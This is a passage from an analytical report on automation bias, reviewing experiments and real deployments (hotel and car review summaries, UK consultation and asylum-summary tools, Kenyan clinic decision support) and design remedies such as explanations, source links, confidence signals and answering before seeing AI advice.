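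*Augmentation or erosion?* also found a difference by experience. In its study, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% and 46% correctly. Part of each drop comes from losing a helpful suggestion, and the study has no unaided ratings to show how much.

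Profession and task can also matter, though their effects are hard to separate. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they trusted these less on average than the correct ones. The paper contrasts this with a study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI overall. The dermatologists judged images in their own specialty, while the other participants read short descriptions of primary care cases.

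The effect of the error rate is the least certain, because none of these experiments varied how often the advice was wrong while keeping the errors themselves the same. Frequent errors give people more chances to become suspicious, but they also lower the average score, even if people are no more likely to follow each piece of wrong advice. The explanations in the last column of the table are therefore partly conjecture.

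| Participants and task | How often the advice was wrong | Cost of a mistake to the participant | Result | Likely reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, six written cases | Half the time | A lower score on fictitious cases | 73% score, against 85% with error-free advice | The average includes correct advice, and about 30% of doctors never consulted the AI |
| Physicians, simulated consultations | Result covers wrong suggestions only | No harm to a real patient | Same wrong diagnosis in 57% of cases, against 40% with the suggestion hidden | Many physicians would have made the same mistake alone |
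| Radiologists, mammograms | 30%, after ten correct suggestions | A wrong rating in a test | 20% to 46% correct, against 80% to 82% with right suggestions | The early suggestions built trust, and the result separates right from wrong advice |
| Teachers, one pupil's exercise | Always | None, with a fixed donation to charity | 47% of a harsh error corrected under the AI label, 54% under a colleague's | The fair grade was easy to work out |
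| Adults, choosing job applicants | No single choice was wrong | None, with a fixed fee | Up to 90% of choices followed the bias | The applicants were equally good, so following cost nothing |
| Adults, film questions without money | Almost always | None | 9% correct, against 27.5% without AI | People knew little about the subject and had no reason to expect errors |
| Adults, film questions with money | Almost always | 10 cents | 14% to 17% correct, against 27% to 33% without AI | Mistakes cost money, so people relied on the advice less |

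## What has happened where these systems are in use?

Companies, government departments and clinics have introduced text mining systems for real decisions, where most of the advice is sound and mistakes have consequences. In most laboratory experiments on automation bias, by contrast, researchers choose the advice, often because it is wrong. Some of the organisations using these systems have published results, but many of them measured something other than the systems' influence on decisions.

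### Do review summaries help shoppers choose better?

*When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews* (Wang, Tong and Dong, 2025) analyses a field experiment on the travel site Trip.com. AI summaries of hotel reviews increased bookings, and users spent less effort on detailed reviews and looked at more hotels instead. Summaries that did more than repeat the human reviews were particularly effective, which suggests that travellers learned something from them. But travellers will also book more readily if the summaries are flattering, and they will be less likely to read the complaints. The increase in bookings therefore doesn't show on its own that travellers found better hotels.

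A larger trial shows that a purchase reveals little about the quality of a choice. Between November 2024 and August 2025, Choi, Ghose and colleagues, in *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, randomly assigned 152,634 users of an Asian car-sales platform to seven groups of between 21,000 and 23,000 users. One group saw no review summary. The other six saw either a balanced summary or one that listed only strengths, labeled as written by AI, labeled as written by a human editor, or unlabeled. The average car cost about $62,000, and buyers normally consulted a dealer before buying.

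| Summary | Label | Requests for a dealer consultation | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1,741 | 60 |
| Strengths and weaknesses | None | 1,752 | 70 |
| | Human editor | 1,709 | 97 |
| | AI | 2,164 | 38 |
| Strengths only | None | 1,934 | 85 |
| | Human editor | 1,905 | 110 |
| | AI | 1,768 | 87 |

In a trial with car shoppers, adding an AI label to a balanced summary of reviews increased consultations with dealers by 24% but cut purchases by 46%. Choi and colleagues suggest that shoppers believe an AI has processed all the reviews, which makes both the strengths and the weaknesses more credible. In their view, the strengths persuade shoppers to contact a dealer, but the weaknesses put them off when it is time to pay. Both effects were stronger for cars with more reviews, as this explanation predicts, but the trial did not directly test what shoppers believed.

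Holtz notes that comparing so many groups makes chance findings more likely, and that the pattern appears in only a couple of them. When the summary listed only strengths, the AI label slightly reduced consultations and made almost no difference to purchases. The drop from 70 purchases to 38 is probably not due to chance, but it doesn't establish a general rule about AI labels.

The three groups with balanced summaries got the same information about the cars under different labels, yet one group bought more than twice as many cars as another. Leaving out the weaknesses also raised total purchases across the three labels from 205 to 282, with most of the increase under the AI label. Shoppers who weren't shown the weaknesses knew less about the cars but bought more of them, so the increase looks like the result of persuasion rather than better choices.

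Outcomes after the purchase are a better guide. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analysed seven randomised experiments from 2023 and 2024 on a large cross-border shopping site. The AI's tasks included answering shoppers' questions, interpreting searches and writing product descriptions, but not summarising reviews. A chatbot that answered questions before a purchase raised sales by 16.3% compared with no live help, and better search and product descriptions each raised sales by about 2% to 3%. The AI had no detectable effect on sales through advertising. Return rates and customer ratings did not get worse, and in some cases improved.

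This is some evidence that the AI didn't persuade many people to make purchases they regretted. But if sales rose by 3% and the extra buyers returned 10% of their purchases instead of the usual 5%, the overall return rate would rise only from 5% to about 5.15%, which is easy to miss. People also keep cheap goods that disappoint them because returning them is a nuisance. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of better information from that of more persuasive wording.

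A more informative measure would be how many of every thousand visitors buy a product, keep it, and say, after reading all its reviews, that they would buy it again. This would still miss people whom a summary wrongly discouraged from buying. Sales figures for a whole site are even harder to interpret. Wang and Wang found in *Does AI-Generated Review Summarization Affect Consumer Purchasing Behavior?* that Amazon's summaries increased purchases, but the sales ranks discussed earlier suggest that some of those purchases went to sellers with fake reviews.

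### How summaries change later reviews

A summary of reviews can also influence what later customers write, and their reviews become the source for the next summary. TripAdvisor added AI summaries to some hotels' pages in November 2023, while Expedia had none. Cheng, Gao and colleagues, in *The Effect of Review Summary*, compared reviews of the same 619 American hotels on both sites for three months before and after the change. Relative to Expedia, the number of new reviews per month on TripAdvisor fell by about 18%, and their average rating rose by 0.056 points. The reviews also became about 4% shorter, though the evidence for this is weaker. Comparing the same hotels on two sites rules out causes such as a renovation, but not other changes TripAdvisor made in those months.

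Cheng and colleagues give two explanations. Some guests may not bother to write a review because the summary already covers their point. Others, mainly inexperienced reviewers, may imitate the summary's positive and general style. Later reviews did become more like the summaries in topic, tone, length and readability, and their language became less concrete. However, topic similarity rose by only 0.007 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

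The paper attributes the fall in reviews mainly to the loss of strongly negative ones, but its figures make this unlikely. The share of strongly negative reviews fell by 1.2 percentage points. If a hotel had received 100 reviews a month, 10 of them strongly negative, the total would have fallen to 82 and the strongly negative ones to about 7, so only about 3 of the 18 missing reviews would have been strongly negative. Negative reviews fell disproportionately, especially at hotels with fewer than four stars, but most of the missing reviews were probably of other kinds.

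*"Word-of-AI" and Matching Quality* (2025), by the same researchers, reaches a more favourable conclusion. It again finds higher ratings after the summaries appeared, along with less variation between ratings, but argues that travellers were choosing hotels that suited them better. It also reports no sign that reviewers imitated the summaries, which conflicts with the earlier paper. Both explanations predict fewer bad reviews, the earlier one because unhappy guests stay silent and the later one because fewer guests are unhappy. As evidence of better matching, the second paper cites reviews that hotels had requested and improvements in hotel performance. A survey of all guests, including those who never post reviews, would be a stronger test.

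If unhappy guests do stay silent, the system can lose information it needs. Suppose a hotel's summary mentions a noisy lift. The next guests who lose sleep see that others have already complained and don't write a review. Mentions of the lift then fall below the system's threshold, and the next summary omits it, though the lift is as loud as before. Guests may start complaining again once the warning disappears, which could correct the error, but people who book in the meantime get no warning. Three months of data can't show whether such cycles occur.

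### Consultation replies in the UK

Consult, a tool built by the UK government's Incubator for AI, proposes themes for each question in a public consultation. Officials revise the list, and an LLM then assigns the themes to every response. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports the tool's first test on a live consultation, which was about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures in Scotland. Reviewers left the themes unchanged for 60% of responses, and their median check took 23 seconds. The tool's F1 score against their final version was 0.76 out of 1.

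Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a larger consultation, on disability benefits, in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. The tool scored 0.82 against a reviewer, while two reviewers who checked the same responses scored 0.71 against each other. These scores don't support the evaluation's conclusion that Consult is at least as good as a human process, because every reviewer saw the tool's themes first. When two people separately correct the same themes, each will usually end up closer to the tool's version than to the other person's, whether or not the tool's themes were any good.

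The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports two tests of the department's own tool. The tool scored 0.75 against people who had assigned themes without seeing its answers, and 0.93 against people who started from its answers and corrected them. The tool's influence on reviewers may explain some of this gap, but the two tests used different questions, and the second set may have been easier. The department could measure the influence by using one set of responses and randomly choosing which reviewers see the tool's themes.

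The time savings are clearer. The Department for Transport estimates that its tool saves 50% to 70% of the cost and time of a medium-sized consultation. Public Sector Executive reports that Consult sorted over 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in two hours for £240, and that experts spent another 22 hours checking the results. At 19 seconds per check, the median in the benefits consultation, they could check about 4,200 responses in that time, or one in twelve. The savings also depend on how much officials still have to read. In a smaller exercise on digital inclusion, they had to read all 800 responses to write the full report, according to the Incubator for AI.

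Public Sector Executive credits Consult with speeding up the decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator. But none of these evaluations tested whether officials would have reached different decisions after a manual analysis. Makinson and colleagues instead compared how the tool and the reviewers ranked the themes, since policy depends more on which concerns are most common than on exact counts. They call the differences negligible, and on average each theme moved by about one place. Yet on their example question, the top two themes changed places. Consult counted 318 mentions of one and 277 of the other, while the reviewers counted 250 and 329, so an official using Consult's counts would have named a different main public concern from one using the reviewers' counts.

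Consult was also poor at identifying responses that didn't fit its list of themes. It used the label "Other" 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added this label, they also removed "No Reason Given", so the tool had wrongly labelled people who did give a reason. Some reviewers used "Other" by mistake or for any negative comment. The reviewers later found that most of the missing themes had been in the tool's original, longer list, and concluded that they should have trusted the AI more and changed less. They may have been right that they relied on it too little, but this conclusion could also lead them to rely on it too much. An independent analysis of the same responses would be needed to find out which is the case.

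Accurate counts don't guarantee a fair report. Canada's government used four language models to find themes in 64,600 responses to a consultation on AI policy. *An Illusion of Consensus* (Geist, 2026) criticises what the government left out when it described the results.

### Summaries of asylum interviews

Asylum interview transcripts in the UK can exceed 50 pages, and in 2024 the Home Office tested an LLM that summarises them for the officials who decide the claims. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that officials with summaries spent 23 minutes (32%) less on each transcript review. This implies that they still spent about 49 minutes on each one, so they probably didn't rely on the summary alone. The officials logged their own times.

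The pilot could not show how officials respond to a faulty summary, because technical specialists checked every summary beforehand and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. This protected the applicants but also removed the cases in which over-reliance would have done the most damage. If the Home Office introduced the tool without such checks and the error rate stayed the same, officials would receive 90 faulty summaries in every 1,000. These would also be slow to verify, because the summaries had no references to the relevant parts of the transcript.

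The Home Office looked for effects on decisions in three ways. Quality checks on a sample of decisions found similar results with and without summaries. For the most common nationality, outcomes did not differ significantly between the two groups. None of the 11 officials interviewed felt the summaries had influenced their decisions.

None of this rules out a substantial influence. The pilot logged 334 cases with summaries and 95 without. If about half of claims succeed, a comparison this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 16 percentage points in the success rate, and the comparison for a single nationality used fewer cases. The interviews add little, because people can be unaware of how a summary has shaped their view. An official who reads that an applicant "gave inconsistent dates" may read the whole transcript looking for inconsistencies and still sincerely feel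 that they judged the case independently.

Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) adds that summaries are more likely to misrepresent applicants whose first language isn't English. The pilot was too small to test for differences between most groups of applicants. The government has since told Parliament (in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*) that the tool "has not yet been rolled out operationally".

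### A second opinion in Kenyan clinics

Of the systems in use, AI Consult has been tested most thoroughly. It works inside the electronic patient records of Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most Penda patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often work without a doctor to consult. The tool checks the officers' notes as they type and warns them of possible errors, with red alerts for the most serious. Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer called Njeri who heard an unusual sound in an infant's heart. She says the child "would have just gone home" if the tool had not prompted her to make a referral to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

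*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reports that in an early study of 39,849 visits, clinicians with an AI decision support tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These gains depended on active efforts to get clinicians to use the tool. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested whether patients did better. They randomly gave 52 of 103 clinical officers access to a version based on GPT-4o and followed 9,691 patients whom the officers saw between April and July 2025.

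Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. But after adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The direction changed because the trial randomised officers, not patients, so the two groups of officers saw very different numbers of patients at some clinics. At one clinic, 90 patients saw an officer with the tool and 585 saw one without it. The adjusted difference was not statistically significant, and the results are compatible with a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

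An expert panel was more likely to judge that officers with the tool had recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. Agweyu and colleagues treat this as strong evidence of better care, but part of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care, because the panel judged the notes and the tool prompts officers to improve them. The trial found no clear differences in how officers prescribed antibiotics for fever, used malaria drugs, or treated high blood pressure and malnutrition. Patients were equally satisfied in both groups, and the median consultation took 11 minutes with or without the tool.

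The trial also measured how officers responded to advice. Red alerts are useful for this because they appear when the tool's output conflicts with what the officer has recorded. The panel reviewed 1,000 of them and judged 92% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the officers' response unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

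The main problem with these alerts was under-reliance. If all the advice was right, RAIR was between 20% and 77%, depending on how much partial compliance counts. Officers may have had good reasons for not following the advice that the records didn't show, such as a patient who couldn't afford a test. The panel judged only 42 pieces of advice unsafe or inappropriate, too few to estimate reliably how often officers follow bad advice.

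### Comparison with laboratory findings

The evaluations of Consult and the asylum tool measured speed and users' opinions, but did little to test whether the tools changed people's decisions. The commercial trials measured this, but mostly didn't check whether the decisions were good.

| System | Speed and satisfaction | Influence on decisions | Quality of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip.com summaries | Less reading of detailed reviews | More bookings | Not measured |
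| Car-platform summaries | Not measured | Purchases changed with the label and content | Not measured |
| Retail AI tools | Customer ratings no worse | Higher sales in most uses | Returns no worse |
| Consult | Median check of 19 to 23 seconds, and reviewers liked it | Not measured | Not measured, only agreement on themes |
| Asylum summaries | 23 minutes saved, and 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly | Interviews and a small comparison of outcomes | Checks on a sample, with faulty summaries removed |
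| AI Consult | No change in median consultation time or patient satisfaction | Responses to 1,000 red alerts | Better notes, no clear change in treatment failure |

Effects on purchases look smaller in real use than in the laboratory. In Alessa and colleagues' experiment, extreme examples of summaries with the wrong tone raised intended purchases by about 60%. On the car platform, an unlabelled balanced summary raised purchases from 60 to 70, which could easily be chance. Even the unlabelled summary that listed only strengths raised them by less than half. The car buyers were also spending real money, and could read other reviews and talk to a dealer.

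Medical results differ even more. The doctors in Pakistan scored much higher on written cases when they could use an LLM, but the Kenyan trial found no clear benefit for patients. Doctors working on a written case are given the relevant facts and marked on their reasoning, while most clinic patients recover whatever the officer decides. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest effect on deaths or hospital admissions could require more than 100,000 patients.

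Compliance in Kenya may have been low because the officers had examined the patient and formed a view before the alert appeared. In the film and puzzle experiments, where people followed most wrong advice, they were mainly asked about things they didn't know. The officers' behaviour fits better with the meta-analyses, in which people working with an AI stronger than they were overruled it too often.

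Little is known about how people in these jobs respond to wrong advice. The Home Office could find out without putting any applicant at risk, because it already has the faulty summaries it removed from the pilot. It could give them to officials in a test on closed cases and count how many errors the officials catch.

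## Do explanations, sources and confidence signals help people judge advice?

A recruiter who sees only "82% match" has little basis for deciding whether to trust it. Many designers therefore add information such as a written reason, links to the source text or a signal of the system's confidence. They hope that people who can see why a system gave its advice will notice when it is wrong. In experiments, however, written reasons often make people more likely to accept advice, whether it is right or wrong.

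### How explanations make wrong answers more convincing

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an AI's answer, which was wrong half the time. The answers included an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

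In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked five groups of about 25 people whether an AI's answers to science and mathematics exam problems were correct. Most participants could not solve the problems themselves. Each group saw a different kind of explanation, and one saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it generates while working towards an answer.

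| Experiment | Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Nothing | 67% | 78% | −11 points |
| | Explanation | 78% | 83% | −5 |
| | Source links | 73% | 68% | +5 |
| | Both | 80% | 77% | +3 |
| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 60% | 54% | +6 |
| | Arguments for the answer | 74% | 58% | +16 |
| | Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | +21 |
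| | Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | +15 |
| | Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | +21 |

Some of the differences for Kim and colleagues are negative because they chose questions that most people get wrong, so many participants would have given the AI's wrong answer anyway. Explanations raised agreement with wrong answers by 5 points and with right answers by 11. On these averages, adding explanations would lower accuracy only if more than about 70% of the AI's answers were wrong. But when a wrong answer came without sources, adding an explanation cut the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%.

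People rejected wrong answers more often when the explanation contradicted itself. One wrong answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. Participants still agreed with 70% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those that had consistent ones.

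Palod and colleagues found that people who saw the reasoning trace told right answers from wrong ones just as well as people who saw arguments for and against the answer. This contradicts their conclusion that only the arguments helped. People who saw arguments on both sides did accept the smallest share of wrong answers, 47% compared with 54% for people who saw the answer alone. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a gap of 7 percentage points could easily be chance.

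### When checking is easier than doing the task

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that an explanation helps when checking it takes much less effort than doing the task. If both take about the same effort, people have little reason to read the explanation closely and may accept the advice without checking it.

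In five experiments, 731 people had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with a suggestion from a simulated AI. In most of the experiments, the AI was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. If the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

Drawing the route through the maze made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance in the largest, 50 squares wide, which were hard to solve but comparatively easy to check by following a line. Written directions ("left, up, right") for the same route did not reduce over-reliance, since people had to trace every step themselves. When the line changed colour after crossing a wall, the 15 people who saw it accepted no wrong suggestions. In another experiment, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

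Written reasons for a hiring recommendation are more like the directions than the drawn route, because a recruiter who reads "no management experience" still has to search the CV to check this. A link to the relevant passage can make the check much quicker. In the earlier example, a check took the reviewer 10 minutes and saved only 3 on average. It would be worthwhile if links cut it to 2 minutes.

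However, links lead only to what the summary includes, so they don't reveal omissions. If half of the errors are omissions, the quicker check saves an average of 1.5 minutes, which is again less than the time it takes.

### Do people open the sources?

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people clicked a link in only 22% to 28% of the cases that included one, and 189 of the 308 people never clicked. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click and about 20% for those who had no links. Careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

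In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess eight claims from fact-checking websites with the help of an AI's verdict, which was wrong half the time. They made the sources easier to reach by letting participants open two evidence documents in the same window. One group also saw a written explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a percentage for the AI's certainty.

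Overall, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. Participants said they had used the evidence in 68% of their decisions and the explanation in 52%. Written explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading: 83% of the group without them opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% of the two groups with them. But people with explanations did not follow wrong advice significantly more often. The rates were 32% with an explanation of uncertainty, 39% with an explanation of the verdict and 36% with neither.

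Convenience probably explains part of the difference in how often people opened sources, but the tasks also differed. Warren and colleagues asked people to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, which directed attention to whether the AI was reliable. Choosing more research also took no extra effort, since nobody had to do it. Because every group had the documents, the experiment can't show how much the documents reduced over-reliance.

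Warren and colleagues balanced the claims so that the AI was right equally often at high and low certainty, which meant the certainty percentages didn't indicate which verdicts were correct. Participants still used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones. A confidence signal can therefore change how much people rely on advice without helping them identify the right advice.

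### Three formats for a diagnosis

The form of an explanation may also matter. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. A control group worked without an LLM, and the others received unaltered GPT-4 output in one of three formats. The ranges in the last two columns depend on whether the model's explanation was correct.

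| Format | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over the control group (95% confidence interval) | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 65% for the first, 80% for all five | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
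| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

The last column shows that radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often when they saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning as when they saw a plain answer. This gives little support to Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise the model's mistakes. Radiologists who saw the reasoning did better partly because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step.

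Radiologists still did better with the step-by-step format after a statistical model adjusted for the accuracy of the advice. But the format's effect was not significant in the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. In those cases, radiologists with the list did slightly better (96% correct) than those with step-by-step reasoning (94%). Spitzer and colleagues reply that this comparison leaves out the cases where the advice made the most difference.

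The high rate at which radiologists followed wrong diagnoses from the list also needs cautious interpretation. The first diagnosis on the list was wrong in only seven of the 20 cases, and the step-by-step diagnosis was wrong in only four. Radiologists may have found some of those cases difficult even without advice.

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop considering anything else. In their example, a woman's cancer began as a melanoma in her eye, but melanoma was not on the list. A list of themes from a public consultation could similarly discourage officials from looking for concerns that the software missed.

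### A traffic light based on other models

After their trial with AI-trained doctors in Pakistan, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a possible remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. The control group could see only the recommendations. The treatment group could also see a note of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic-light confidence rating for each recommendation.

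The trial's registration, reproduced by ClinicalTrials.Veeva, explains how the light works. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the system takes the average:

m = (c₁ + c₂ + c₃) / 3

The light is red when the average rating is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests, orange when it is at least that accuracy but below 100%, and green only when it is 100%. If ChatGPT's accuracy is 85%, for example, ratings of 95%, 90% and 40% average 75% and give a red light, while ratings of 95%, 95% and 92% average 94% and give an orange one.

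The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, the group scored about 15 points higher on those cases. The confidence interval is wide, so the true benefit could be small.

Qazi and colleagues tested the accuracy note and the traffic light together, so their separate effects are unknown. The light may have mattered more. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a trial in which a general warning lowered people's trust in AI but did not reduce the influence of specific false information. An average accuracy figure is also general, whereas a red light identifies a particular recommendation to check.

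### When the checking models make the same mistake

The test of the physicians' traffic light was relatively easy because the researchers had inserted the errors. In normal use, the light would have to catch mistakes that an LLM makes by itself, and other LLMs may make the same ones. Suppose a hiring system treats "ran wages administration" as unrelated to payroll, and all three checking models do the same. They would rate the faulty summary highly, and the light would be orange or green. The recruiter would then have more reason to trust the summary than without the light.

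Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often LLMs make the same mistake when judging which of two responses is better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, and each was right 91% to 93% of the time. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. At that rate, two models that are each wrong in 8% of cases would both be wrong in about 5% of cases, compared with 0.64% if their errors were independent. When one was wrong, the other would also be wrong about 60% of the time.

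For n models with an average error correlation of ρ, a common approximation of the number of independent judges they are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Three models with a correlation of 0.56 provide about as much information as 1.4 independent models (3 / 2.12). This figure does not measure the accuracy of their majority vote.

Using models from different companies may not reduce shared errors much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, but Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation within one company as between companies. Both found that more accurate models tend to share more errors. Adding five smaller open models to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the three models from different companies still had a more accurate majority vote on the main test.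 *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between LLMs and a different kind of AI judge.

When a model checks data, the references it cites can also be wrong. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review protocol* (2025), researchers planted errors in data taken from published documents and asked an LLM to find them. It accepted nine of ten wrong publication dates. It also missed 40 entries that the researchers had swapped, and cited page numbers as if they confirmed the swapped entries.

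### What to show beside a summary of many texts

Users of a summary of reviews or consultation replies need to know whether it is balanced as well as whether each statement is true. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) describes a tool that splits a summary into separate claims, links each to passages in the sources, and labels whether the passages support it, contradict it or provide too little evidence. In a user study, the tool worked better for checking relevance and consistency than a version with ordinary citations and access to the sources.

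Researchers have tested some ways of displaying the sources with users, while others are still only proposals or have little direct evidence behind them.

| Display | Example | Evidence from these studies |
|---|---|---|
| Links to source passages | "Storage fills up quickly" opens the review it came from | Tested. Links reduced agreement with wrong answers, but few people clicked |
| Quotations | The summary includes the reviewer's own words | Tested only as part of longer explanations, with no clear effect on following wrong advice |
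| Counts of dissenting texts | "2 of 18 reviewers like the battery" | Amazon displays similar counts, but none of these experiments tested their effect |
| Omitted material | "Not in the summary: storage, 9 complaints" | Proposed only |
| Argument graph | An objection about trade, linked to the reply about the trial | Proposed only. The closest test is the small one of arguments for and against |

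When ordinary code applies the threshold, it is easy to build a display of what was omitted. In the example with 70 tablet reviews, the system already has a record that nine reviewers complained about storage, and could list this under the summary. A large consultation would produce a long list, so the system would have to rank the omitted points. Ranking them by frequency would again put rare but serious complaints at the bottom.

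The list would also leave out any complaint that the software failed to recognise. Showing a random sample of the original texts can reveal common omissions, but it is a poor way to find rare dangers. Ten random reviews out of the 70 would have a 77% chance of including at least one of the nine storage complaints, but only a 27% chance of including either of two reports of burns.

An argument graph could help an official see that an objection has an answer, unless the software missed the link between them. Warren and colleagues describe a related proposal, evaluative AI, in which the system gives evidence for and against each option but does not recommend one.

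Even a correct quotation can support an unbalanced summary. Suppose the summary says that buyers praise the tablet's battery and quotes one of the two reviewers who did, but 16 others complained about it. A shopper who follows the link will find a real review, accurately quoted, and would need the count or the other reviews to see the imbalance. Warren and colleagues warn that selective evidence of this kind could be highly persuasive, and that people may find it harder to notice when the documents are long.

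## Does it help to change when and how advice is given?

Designers can change when people see advice, or leave out the recommendation altogether, instead of adding explanations or sources. Employers can also change how much advice one person has to review. None of these changes is sure to help. Among the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, various interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six.

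| Design | What the recruiter experiences | Why it might help | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering first | Records a decision, then sees the advice | The advice can't anchor the first judgement | Has to read the application first |
| Critique | Receives comments on that decision | The comments can point out what the recruiter missed | The software may echo the recruiter |
| Evaluative AI | Sees evidence for and against each option | There is no recommendation to follow | More to read and weigh |
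| Guided reasoning | Answers the software's questions | The recruiter keeps practising | Slower than getting an answer |
| Second opinion | Sees advice from another person or model too | A disagreement prompts a check | Rejects more good advice |

### Answering before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they can accept advice. Doctors were already using checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose when Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to AI in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately in the ordinary designs, but in the cognitive forcing designs participants had to either answer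 first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see them.

| Choice of ingredient | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance but barely changed overall accuracy, because people caught more of the AI's mistakes but also rejected more of its good advice. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, and the averages imply that accuracy on the rest fell from about 72% to 67%. Even with cognitive forcing, people did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

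The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so a pause may help as much as recording an answer. Participants found these designs more complex, and the more people liked or trusted a system, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong. An organisation that chose a design by staff satisfaction could therefore pick one that leads staff to miss more errors.

Making a judgment before seeing the advice takes longer with text than with pictures of meals. A recruiter who has to judge each of 300 applications before seeing its summary must spend 25 hours reading, which defeats the purpose of the summaries. Applying the rule only to the twenty applicants at the top of the list takes less than two hours, but it doesn't help people whom the software ranked too low.

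### Why answering first didn't help with heart sounds

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested the effect of answering before seeing an AI's advice with 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. Half saw the AI's classification before they heard each recording, and the other half gave their own answer first. The AI's accuracy fell from 90% in the first block to 60%, 50% and finally 0%, but the researchers had told all participants that it had been 96% accurate in validation.

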